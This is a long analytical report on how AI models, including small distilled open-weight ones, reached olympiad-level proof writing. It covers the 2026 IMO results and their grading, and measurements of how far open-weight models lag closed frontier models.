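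QED-Nano's developers published everything. The model has only 4 billion parameters, and its first weights date from 12 February 2026, according to *QED-Nano SFT* (2026), a page by the hosting company Featherless AI. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *QED-Nano* that they began with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate 7,500 proofs of olympiad problems written by DeepSeekMath-V2. Using only 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, worked better than using them all. For the reinforcement learning that followed, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote marking schemes for about 5,000 problems, and a small open-weight OpenAI model did the marking. They also trained QED-Nano to summarise an unfinished attempt and continue from the summary, which lets it work on a problem for much longer than a single response allows.

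On IMO-ProofBench, QED-Nano scored 40.0% on its own and 56.9% with a scaffold that repeatedly merges several proofs into new ones. The scaffold used 22 times as many tokens. DeepSeekMath-V2, which is 170 times the size of QED-Nano, scored 57.9% in the same test, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. DeepSeekMath-V2 apparently had no scaffold in this comparison, so the similar scores don't show that the two models are equally capable. It had scored 80.2% with its own search and DeepSeek's expert graders.

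Qu and colleagues don't report an IMO total, but they had an experienced evaluator review a sample of the proofs. The only large disagreement with the automatic grader was over Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, the geometry problem. QED-Nano had turned it into a long coordinate calculation, and the evaluator judged the proof incorrect because it had an algebra error and too many gaps.

In March, Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reported that its model scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO. A 2015 gold medallist, who is also one of the paper's authors, marked the solutions except the one to Problem 2. The model had solved that problem with a very long coordinate calculation, and the team thought a person would find it hard to verify every step, so a language model with a reference solution and a marking scheme awarded the 7 points. The human marks add up to 28, the silver cutoff, so the gold depends on machine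 grading of the kind of proof on which Qu and colleagues' evaluator had overruled a machine. The proof may well be correct, but the claim is weaker than a fully human-marked 35.

### How much of the score comes from the search?

SU-01, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities, is the same size as Nemotron-Cascade 2 and has better evidence behind it. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model with a search and without one, in which case it writes its answer in a single pass.

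| Exam and method | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, single pass | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| IMO 2025, with search | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026, single pass | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| USAMO 2026, with search | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |

The search uses Huang and Yang's loop and stops a run after ten failed checks in a row. On the USAMO problems, a typical first draft took 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check 29,000. A draft that needed one revision and then passed the required five checks would use about 330,000 tokens. A problem that used every permitted round could take more than 30 million.

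On the 2025 IMO, the search raised SU-01 from bronze level to gold. Of the 14 extra points, 12 came from Problems 1 and 3, on which the single pass had earned one point each, and two came from fixing nearly complete proofs. An automatic grader marked the single-pass answers and human experts marked the search answers, so the true gain could be a few points larger or smaller.

Adding a search to an ordinary model will not necessarily yield 14 points. The Qwen model in Nous Research's scaffold scored only 24 of 120. According to a description of QED-Nano carried by FriendliAI, a hosting company, QED-Nano's scaffold barely helped the original, untrained Qwen model. A search can only find and repair proofs that the model sometimes nearly gets right, and the model must also recognise them. Huang and Yang needed no training of their own because Google had already trained Gemini.

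On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, the model Li and colleagues started from scored 6.2%. Training raised the score to 38.1%, and the search then raised it to 49.5%, so almost three quarters of the improvement came from training.

### What Nvidia took from DeepSeek

Moshkov and colleagues started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model that Nvidia had released in June 2026. They made two versions specialised for proofs, both drawing on DeepSeek's work.

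For one version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 15,879 hard problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and could revise any proof that fell short up to three times. Following the design of DeepSeekMath-V2, the team added judgements of these proofs and assessments of whether those judgements were reliable. Filtering left 414,890 examples, about 70% of which teach the model to judge proofs rather than write or revise them.

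The team trained the other version with reinforcement learning. They ran Nemotron on each problem four times, used DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to judge the attempts, and kept the 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved at least once but not every time, since a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. The reward is largely the one used for DeepSeekMath-V2, without the part for the model's assessment of its own proof.

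Nvidia also took the outline of its search from DeepSeek:

1. The general model and the two specialists write 384 proofs of a problem between them. They work from eight different prompts. One tells the model to prove a few lemmas first, for example, and another to look for counterexamples.
2. Each specialist checks every proof eight times and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. The program accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.
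3. If no proof passes, the program takes the 16 best so far and attaches up to eight critiques to each. The three models then write 192 revisions, which go back to step 2. The search ends after eight rounds at most.
4. The search leaves up to three finalists. Each model marks each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7, and the proof with the highest average goes to the IMO. If the program has accepted nothing, it submits the best-ranked proof.

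The rule in step 2 is extremely strict. Moshkov and colleagues tested it on 300 proofs, using a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to decide which were correct. The 16 checks accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs, but they also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The sample contained many difficult cases, so both rates would differ on ordinary proofs. The strictness is sensible because a wrongly accepted proof can end the search, while a wrongly rejected one stays in the pool and can still be selected. When the team required only 14 perfect scores, the share of incorrect proofs accepted rose to 17%.

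Using both specialists also helped more than making more attempts with one. On 30 test problems worth 210 points, the best first-round proofs from the reinforcement-learning version earned 135 points with 128 attempts per problem and 139 with 256. Combining the first 128 attempts with 64 from the other specialist took about as many tokens as the 256 attempts and earned 159 points.

### Thirty points at the 2026 olympiad

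The system solved four of the six problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6. The four complete solutions were worth 28 points, one short of gold, so the system reached gold only because of the partial marks. The companies' gold scores in 2025 had come entirely from complete proofs.

The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the other two submissions within 100. The search continued until the time limit without improving the score. In total it used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours on GB200s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. That averages more than 500 chips running at once over two sessions of four and a half hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the computing time would cost about $24,000.

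The system used more than half of its tokens on Problems 3 and 6 without producing a complete proof of either. It had used about 290 million tokens and 610 GPU-hours on the other four problems by the time it completed their proofs. Problem 1 took under 6 million tokens and Problem 2 took 227 million.

The verifiers also scored the proofs for those two problems, 3 and 6, too highly. The search never fully accepted a proof of either, but its scores implied a total of about 32 points, two more than the IMO awarded, and the whole difference came from these problems. Moshkov and colleagues later gave the proofs to their jury of rival models, which made the same mistake. The error was small but larger than the system's margin above the gold cutoff, so agreement between models from several companies is not a safe replacement for human graders when a score is close to a medal boundary.

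The team also let the search continue after the deadline. After more than eight hours, it found a better attempt at Problem 6, and human mathematicians without the official marking scheme gave that attempt 4 of 7 points. The attempt at Problem 3 did not improve.

### What distillation saves, and what it doesn't

DeepSeek needed mathematicians to mark proofs before it could train its first verifier, but later developers could download the finished one. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeekMath-V2 on 32 GPUs as the judge for SU-01's training. Within 77 days of DeepSeekMath-V2's release, Qu and colleagues had trained a small model on its proofs. Anyone may use the weights, so DeepSeek could not have stopped either team. Nvidia has now also published its own training examples, so developers no longer have to run DeepSeek's models to generate them.

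In single-pass tests on IMO-ProofBench, SU-01 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that wrote its training examples, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. SU-01 scored 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 56.0%, a difference too small to mean much.

Imitation alone did not achieve this. SU-01's score on problems with checkable answers fell from 69.2% to 59.8% after the distillation stage, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 77.2%. QED-Nano learned to write text that looked like long proofs but lacked their substance, and when it was failing it often rambled for hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training a model to reproduce a search is harder still. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) puts one run of QED-Nano's scaffold at 39 calls and about 1.5 million tokens, several times more than its authors could train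 a model on. Other developers can copy the scaffold's code for free but have to pay for the computation for every run.

Student models may also inherit mistakes from the models they learn from. Nvidia's verifiers wrongly accepted some proofs, including one that assumed the columns of a grid could be rearranged freely, and SU-01 made the same kind of error on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. Both systems had learned from DeepSeek models, but two cases are too few to show that the error came from those models.

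The largest expense is training the underlying general model. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens and then used more than ten specialised teacher models to improve it, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Even the small models are built on models that were expensive to train. Nemotron-Cascade 2 builds on a model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that this underlying model was trained on about 25 trillion tokens of text.

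This general training matters more than the olympiad recipe. On Nvidia's 30 test problems, the unmodified Nemotron 3 Ultra earned 162 of 210 points when it ran the search alone. The better of the two specialists earned 180, and all three models together earned 188. A follower can download the general model for nothing, but only as long as some company keeps paying to train such models and giving them away. (Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so, because people who run them need chips.)

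The amount of hardware still needed varies widely. SU-01's developers used 8 GPUs for distillation and 64 for reinforcement learning, plus the 32 for the judge. Nvidia used 512 GPUs for distillation and 1,088 for reinforcement learning. A university could afford the first setup but probably not the second. Nvidia also commissioned 200 new olympiad problems with Titu Andreescu, a well-known author of such problems, because it needed test questions that no model had seen.

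### Had the models already seen the 2025 problems?

The 2025 IMO problems and their solutions have been online since July 2025, so any later model may have been exposed to them. The solutions could be in the model's general training text, or in the training data of a teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. Developers can also tune a system to an old exam without training on it. Nvidia's team, for example, included the 2025 IMO among the 133 problems it used to track the progress of its reinforcement learning.

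As a precaution, Qu and colleagues removed all 2025 contest problems from QED-Nano's training set, and Li and colleagues filtered out known test problems before asking DeepSeek's model for solutions. Neither step can remove the influence of text that a general model was already trained on.

SU-01's single-pass marks are some evidence against memorisation, since a model that could recite the published solutions would be unlikely to score only 1 of 7 on Problem 1, the easiest on the paper. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* notes that the model's solution to Problem 2 resembles OpenAI's published one. This looks more like memorisation, but SU-01 and QED-Nano also used coordinates on that problem, so language models may simply tend to solve geometry problems that way.

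Results on newer exams avoid most of these doubts. Nvidia's 30 points at the 2026 IMO are the most reliable, because the system received the problems during the contest and official graders marked its answers. Nomos 1 came out so soon after the 2025 Putnam that its training could hardly have included the solutions. SU-01's result on the March 2026 USAMO is nearly as reliable because its starting model and DeepSeek teacher both date from 2025, although its developers collected training problems from websites that also post USAMO papers.

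That USAMO result is the best evidence that a 30-billion-parameter model can reach this level on problems it has not seen. SU-01 scored 35 points, ten above the contest's gold line and equal to the best score among 340 students. Its score was 83% of the available marks, between the scores that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached without a search when MathArena tested them on the same exam.

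## The 2026 olympiad as a test on unseen problems

Students sat the 2026 IMO in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. Within about ten days, developers and outside testers had reported perfect scores for seven AI systems. A year earlier, no AI system had solved all six problems. The 2026 problems were too new to be in the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized published solutions.

The 2026 exam also separated weaker systems better. Epoch AI had blamed bad luck for how little could be learned from the 2025 exam, but in 2026 the difficulty rose more gradually. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test of eight models by the software company Cline, reports that the median contestant earned 7 points on Problems 1 and 4, one on Problem 2, two on Problem 5 and none on Problems 3 and 6. A score of 29 was enough for gold, and the IMO ranks students with that score joint 40th.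 Two of them had each solved four problems and earned one point on Problem 6.

### The official entries

The IMO again let developers enter officially. They received the problems only after the students had finished and had to return their solutions within a set time, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), a Chinese social-media company, said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. The rules apparently did not limit hardware, since Nvidia's official entry used an average of more than 500 chips at once.

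Two official entrants announced perfect scores of 42 points that week. Xiaohongshu, taking part for the first time, entered a language model called dots-note-3.0, and Huawei entered its AI assistant, Celia. Seven of the 666 students scored 42.

Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's perfect scores are the best supported because the IMO graded them, but the public knows of them through the companies. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score in 2025, while AFP quotes no such confirmation for these two. Both scores are probably right, since the IMO could easily have contradicted a false claim.

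Neither company appears to have needed an enormous model. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was still a test version and the lightest model in its family, which also includes the larger jazz and aria. Xiaohongshu promised to make the model open-source "in the near future" but gave no date.

Celia may rely even more on open technology. 0dev's short post *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes Celia, called Xiaoyi in Chinese, as an agent system built on the open-source model openPangu 2.0 Pro and running on Huawei's own Ascend chips. If the post is right, a rival could start from the same model but would still have to build an agent system around it. The post is a weak source, so these technical details need better confirmation.

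The only other official result made public is Nvidia's 30 points, which the company published in September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not announced official entries for 2026, and it is unclear whether either took part. Developers can withhold disappointing results, so there may have been more entries than these three.

### Twenty-four proofs from Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after the second exam session, and reported a perfect score for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, two months before the contest.

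Opus 5 received each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. It had no tools or scaffold, and each response could be up to 256,000 tokens long. Anthropic collected four separate proofs of each problem, 24 in all.

A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked it against published solutions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then graded every proof. A proof counted as correct only if all three models judged it correct, and all 24 passed. Human experts also graded one proof per problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance by its position in the packet, and gave all six full marks.

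The human grades are stronger evidence than the model grades. Two of the three judging models came from the company whose model was under test, and MathArena had found that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded too generously on the USAMO that spring. Requiring all three judges to agree helps, but they could still all miss the same error. For the other 18 proofs, the only evidence is that the models accepted them. On one of the 24 proofs, the model ran out of tokens, and Anthropic had it try again with less thinking.

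Even so, the 24 proofs amount to four perfect papers in a row, which is much harder to achieve than one. A model with only a 47% chance of a perfect paper would still produce four in a row about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore can't show that Opus 5 would almost always score 42, but it makes a lucky streak by an unreliable model improbable. A year earlier, GPT-5 had averaged 16 points in MathArena's test.

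### Two tests of public models

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems himself. According to AFP, he claimed on LinkedIn that all four scored 42: Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were reportedly GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

AFP doesn't name a grader for any of Das's four scores. AxiomProver's proofs are in Lean, so a person would have to check only its translations of the problems.

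Cline ran a larger comparison and published the models' solutions. It ran the test with its own coding agent, a program that lets a language model carry out programming work, and it sells software built around that agent. The headline result, a gold-level score for 12 cents, is good advertising for a product that works with cheap models. The test is still the more useful one, because Cline reports the marks for every problem and acknowledges several weaknesses.

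Each model received a problem and a single instruction to submit its strongest complete solution. Its only tool was for submitting the solution, and the company checked the records for web browsing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, using a marking scheme and reference solutions, some in Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements between the two markers.

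The table brings together the results on the 2026 paper, including the tests by AutoFyn's developers.

| System | Score (of 42) | Who ran it | Who graded it | Time, cost or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | 42 | Huawei, official entry | IMO | Not given |
| dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Xiaohongshu, official entry | IMO | Not given |
| Nvidia's open recipe | 30 | Nvidia, official entry | IMO | 2.31 billion tokens; 4,800 GPU-hours |
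| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Anthropic | Three models; human experts for 6 of 24 proofs | Up to 256,000 tokens per proof |
| AxiomProver | 42 | Das | No grader named; proofs in Lean | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42 | Das | No grader named | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Das | No grader named | Reportedly 3.8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 42 | Das | No grader named | Reportedly 17.4 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42 | AutoFyn | Models; three former medallists reviewed their audits | Not given |
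| GLM 5.2 | 20.7, or 32.0 with AutoFyn's scaffold | AutoFyn | Models; three former medallists reviewed their audits | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Cline | Two models, with a third for disagreements | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | Cline | Same | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | Cline | Same | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline | Same | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | Cline | Same | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | Cline | Same | $1.07 |
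| GLM 5.2 | 21 | Cline | Same | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | Cline | Same | $0.23 |

None of these tests, except possibly AutoFyn's, evaluated a Google model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro helped grade two of them. Any ranking of developers based on the 2026 olympiad problems is therefore incomplete.

By 2026, the delay before the public could use models capable of olympiad-level mathematics had almost disappeared for OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. The public had waited months in 2025 for a model that could match the results OpenAI and Google had announced. In 2026, an investor who had not helped build the models could test them on the new olympiad problems within days, and Anthropic released Opus 5 to the public on the day it published the model's score.

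### Why Kimi K3 scored both 42 and 35

Das and Cline tested three of the same models and got nearly the same results for two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in both tests. Claude Fable 5 lost one point on Problem 3 in Cline's test, and a different grader might not have deducted it. The results differ more for Kimi K3, which solved every problem in Das's test but earned only 4 points on Problem 2 and 3 points on Problem 6 in Cline's.

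Cline ran every model several times and kept the best mark on each problem, which makes the gap harder to explain because this method can raise a total greatly. A model that solves each of six problems 70% of the time has a 12% chance of a perfect paper in one run (0.7⁶), but an 85% chance if a tester keeps the best of three tries at each problem. Kimi K3 was scored this way and still finished seven points below the score Das reported.

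A lenient grader could explain some of the difference. Nvidia's jury of rival models had overrated flawed proofs on the same paper. If Das relied on a model to mark Kimi's answers, that model could have missed a gap. But unless the grader gave full marks to two seriously incomplete proofs, Kimi must have written better ones for Das.

Better proofs are quite plausible, because scaffolds can make a difference of this size. AutoFyn's scaffold added 11.3 points to GLM 5.2's score on the same six problems. Without the scaffold, AutoFyn's developers and Cline got almost identical scores for GLM 5.2. Das's run of Kimi K3 reportedly took 17.4 hours, or nearly three hours per problem if the model worked on them one at a time. It may therefore have had many more rounds of work than Cline's single instruction allowed.

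Technical faults may also have lowered Kimi's score. Partway through, Cline found bugs in its agent that affected how models called the submission tool, and fixed them before making further attempts. Cline also warns that retries, small prompt changes and problems at companies that host open-weight models can shift the scores.

The difference in scaffolds and working time is the most likely main cause. Kimi K3 was probably at gold level in either case. Cline's graders accepted four complete proofs, worth 28 points, so the model needed only one of its seven partial marks to reach 29. The perfect score will remain much less certain until someone with olympiad experience marks the proofs from Das's run.

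### What 12 cents bought

DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points are less secure than Kimi's 35. The model solved Problems 1, 4 and 5, worth 21 points, and earned the other nine through partial credit of 4, 3 and 2. It needed eight of those nine to reach gold. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro also solved those three problems and earned nine points of partial credit. Nvidia's official 30 came from four complete proofs and only two points of partial credit.

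IMO markers seem to give fewer marks in the middle of the scale than Cline's graders do. The IMO's page for one national team lists 36 marks, only two of them between 2 and 6. Cline's graders gave the three 30-point models 18 marks, and half were in that range. The comparison is weak because a team of six is a small sample, and because a stuck model still writes several pages while a student may hand in very little. But any of these three models would drop from gold to silver if an official marker took off two points.

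Cline's figures cover only the cost of each model's best run. A user who wanted the same result would also have to pay for the other attempts and then work out which proof was best. Twenty runs at about 12 cents each would still cost only $2.43, but human grading would cost far more than the proofs.

Cline calls V4 Flash the only model so far that can run on a small local setup and win gold. But it has 284 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active at a time, and at one byte per parameter the weights alone would need four data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The one much smaller model in the test, Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, scored 16, the same as the median student. SU-01, a specialised model of about the same size as Qwen, had scored 35 on the 2025 paper, but with an extensive search.

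Cline also stresses that DeepSeek did not train V4 Flash specifically for olympiads. The model may still have been trained on relevant data, since DeepSeek had used its proof-training data for a variant of its previous general model. Either way, a general open-weight model came close to the gold cutoff on a new exam without repeated drafting and checking. Eight months earlier, DeepSeekMath-V2 had needed specialised training and thousands of revisions to reach gold on an old exam.

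### What separated the perfect scores

Models with almost the same score cost very different amounts to run. In Cline's test, Claude Fable 5 cost more than five times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored one point less. Kimi K3 also cost more than Sol, though it scored seven points lower. MiMo and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 30 points, but MiMo cost nearly nine times as much. These costs depend on both the company's price per token and how many tokens the model generates, so they don't directly measure computation.

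Kimi K3 was also much slower in Das's test, reportedly taking 17.4 hours against 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Contestants get nine hours in total, so only Sol finished within their time limit. The times depend partly on server load and how many attempts ran at once, but they still matter to a user waiting for an answer.

The difference in tokens is larger still. A full set of six proofs from Claude Opus 5 could use at most about 1.5 million output tokens, not counting the one abandoned attempt. Nvidia's system used 2.31 billion on the same six problems, roughly 1,500 times that maximum, and failed to solve Problems 3 and 6. On those two problems, at least, more search did not make up for a weaker model.

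Formal proofs also need far more text than ordinary ones. AxiomProver used between 6 and 8 million tokens on each of the first three problems of the Putnam in December 2025, according to Axiom Math. That is more than 20 times the token limit for a proof by Opus 5, though a computer can check the formal proof.

Only Opus 5 has a published record of repeated perfect papers, so it is unknown whether the other companies' models are as steady. GPT-5.6 Sol got 42 from both Das and Cline, and Cline points to three other groups that reproduced the score under different settings. But AutoFyn's scaffold had raised Sol's score by 2.0 points, so the model must have averaged 40 or less without it. Das reports a single score and Cline reports the best of several, so neither would show occasional failures. Users who can't check the answers need the steadier model, though those who can may not mind one that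 fails one time in six.

Models with equal olympiad scores also performed very differently on other kinds of reasoning. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on puzzles whose rules they must infer from a few examples, lists a preview of Xiaohongshu's model at 76.8% on its ARC-AGI-2 test. Anthropic reports 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses small interactive games with unexplained rules, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%.

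## Lags in other olympiads, professional work and research mathematics

Olympiad-level mathematics reached an open-weight model 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. For comparison, most general estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight or Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of the variation between estimates comes from how each one converts test scores into months.

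### Epoch AI's four months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.2.

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the best open-weight model available and the latest date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The day's lag is the time since that date. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in score was 8 points.

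The measured lag depends a lot on how "significantly" is defined. The scores have wide margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months.

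Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, was released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 and was already five months old. Under the strict rule, Kimi was at least five months behind at release. The looser rule allows for Kimi's margin of error, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and so includes Gemini 3 Pro's score.

A rough check on these figures comes from Epoch AI, which found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months, so four months is the generous end of the range.

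The open-weight lag does not seem to be shrinking. In October 2025, Epoch AI put it at an average of three months and 7 points since January 2023. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. This average is probably longer partly because the open-weight estimate includes models from American companies such as Meta.

### CAISI's eight months

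The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests models itself instead of collecting published scores. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, then estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task so that

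probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

fits the results as well as possible. Cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics each get equal weight. CAISI then rescales ability so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

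CAISI measures the lag in months by plotting models' ability against their release dates and comparing the American and Chinese trends. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. So the lag is two months or eight, depending on whether DeepSeek or CAISI chose the tests. CAISI's choice is more trustworthy because it fixed its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them are not public. Epoch AI's index relies on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones, perhaps because their developers tune more aggressively to the public tests.

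CAISI tested DeepSeek's model when it was new, while Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day. A follower is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model and then falls behind until its next release, so CAISI should have found a shorter lag than Epoch AI. It found one twice as long, which suggests that the choice of tests matters more than how the lag is calculated.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) compared it with closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to score at least as high was GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the closest match was GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

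The lead among the followers has also changed several times. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro had passed it by April, and GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which a speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion judged the likely new leader. The lag of several months therefore does not depend on one unusually good follower that could drop out.

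### Was 131 days fast?

At first sight, no. It is 4.3 months, close to Epoch AI's average and well inside the range of the other estimates.

But the general estimates count from a model's release, whereas the 131 days run from OpenAI's announcement of a model that nobody outside the company could use. DeepSeekMath-V2 came out a week before Google gave subscribers a successor to its gold-winning system, so there was no open-weight lag measured from that closed release.

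This makes the lag in olympiad mathematics look unusually short, but DeepSeekMath-V2 was a specialised model that needed a very large search, while Epoch AI and CAISI compare general models. The first open general models to score near the gold cutoff without a search were DeepSeek's V4 models of April 2026. They came less than two months after GPT-5.4, the first OpenAI model to pass an independent test at that level, but about four months after GPT-5.2, which may already have been good enough. Between general models, then, the lag in olympiad mathematics was somewhere between short and ordinary.

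### Physics, chemistry and biology

The other school olympiads show longer lags, though the evidence is messier. Many models can't read the graphs and diagrams in these exams, and testers leave out the laboratory work, so the scores here cover theory only.

*HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, September 2025) tested 30 models on 13 physics exams. The closed reasoning models that accept images reached gold on 6 to 12 of them. Open models that accept images mostly stayed at or below bronze, except for Intern-S1, which reached gold on four. Open text-only models did better, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model each reached gold on eight. But no open model tested reached gold on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), where the cutoff was 19.7 of 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.5.

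Eleven months later, *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on physics, chemistry and biology. The table gives some of the results. Olympiad medallists graded the physics and chemistry answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5, and a Gemini model graded those from the other models. The biology exam has an answer key.

| | IPhO 2025 (of 30) | Chemistry 2025 (of 60) | Biology 2023 (of 453) | IPhO 2026 (of 30) | Chemistry 2026 (of 60) |
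|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student | 29.2 | 57.1 | 395.4 | Not given | Not given |
| Gold cutoff | 23.4 | 36.6 | 354.7 | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed, June 2025) | 24.1 | 36.7 | 404 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 (open, summer 2025) | 21.2 | 19.8 | 329 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed, February 2026) | 29.5 | 49.0 | 431 | 29.8 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed, April 2026) | 22.3 | 44.5 | 407 | 26.1 | 46.0 |
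| GLM-5.1 (open, April 2026) | 26.1 | 38.8 | 349 | 29.8 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open, April 2026) | 25.1 | 35.8 | 327 | 29.8 | 49.0 |

In physics, the open models had caught up. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cleared the 2025 gold cutoff, while GPT-5.5 missed it, scoring 22.1 points. On the 2026 exam, both open models tied with the best closed models at a quarter of a point below the maximum, which is another ceiling effect.

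A gap remained in chemistry. On the 2025 exam, GLM-5.1 barely reached gold and DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowly missed it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about ten points higher than GLM-5.1. On the 2026 exam, the two open models in the table were more than five points behind Gemini.

Biology separated open from closed models most clearly. The open models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both missed gold, although the exam had been public for months before their release. Seven models beat the best student, including ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro with 415 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus with 413. Both companies are Chinese, but outsiders can't download either model.

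These results give only rough lags. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 17 June 2025 and GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, so an open-weight model took at most 294 days to reach the same medal in physics and chemistry. An untested open-weight model may have reached it earlier. In biology, no tested open-weight model had matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's medal after about ten months.

The physics lag also depends on the cutoff for gold. Yu and colleagues set it at 19.7 points for the 2025 exam, and Zhao and colleagues set it at 23.4, both using students' theory scores. GLM 4.5 received 21.2 points from human graders, so it was already at gold level in the summer of 2025 under the lower cutoff, which shortens the lag from almost ten months to a few weeks.

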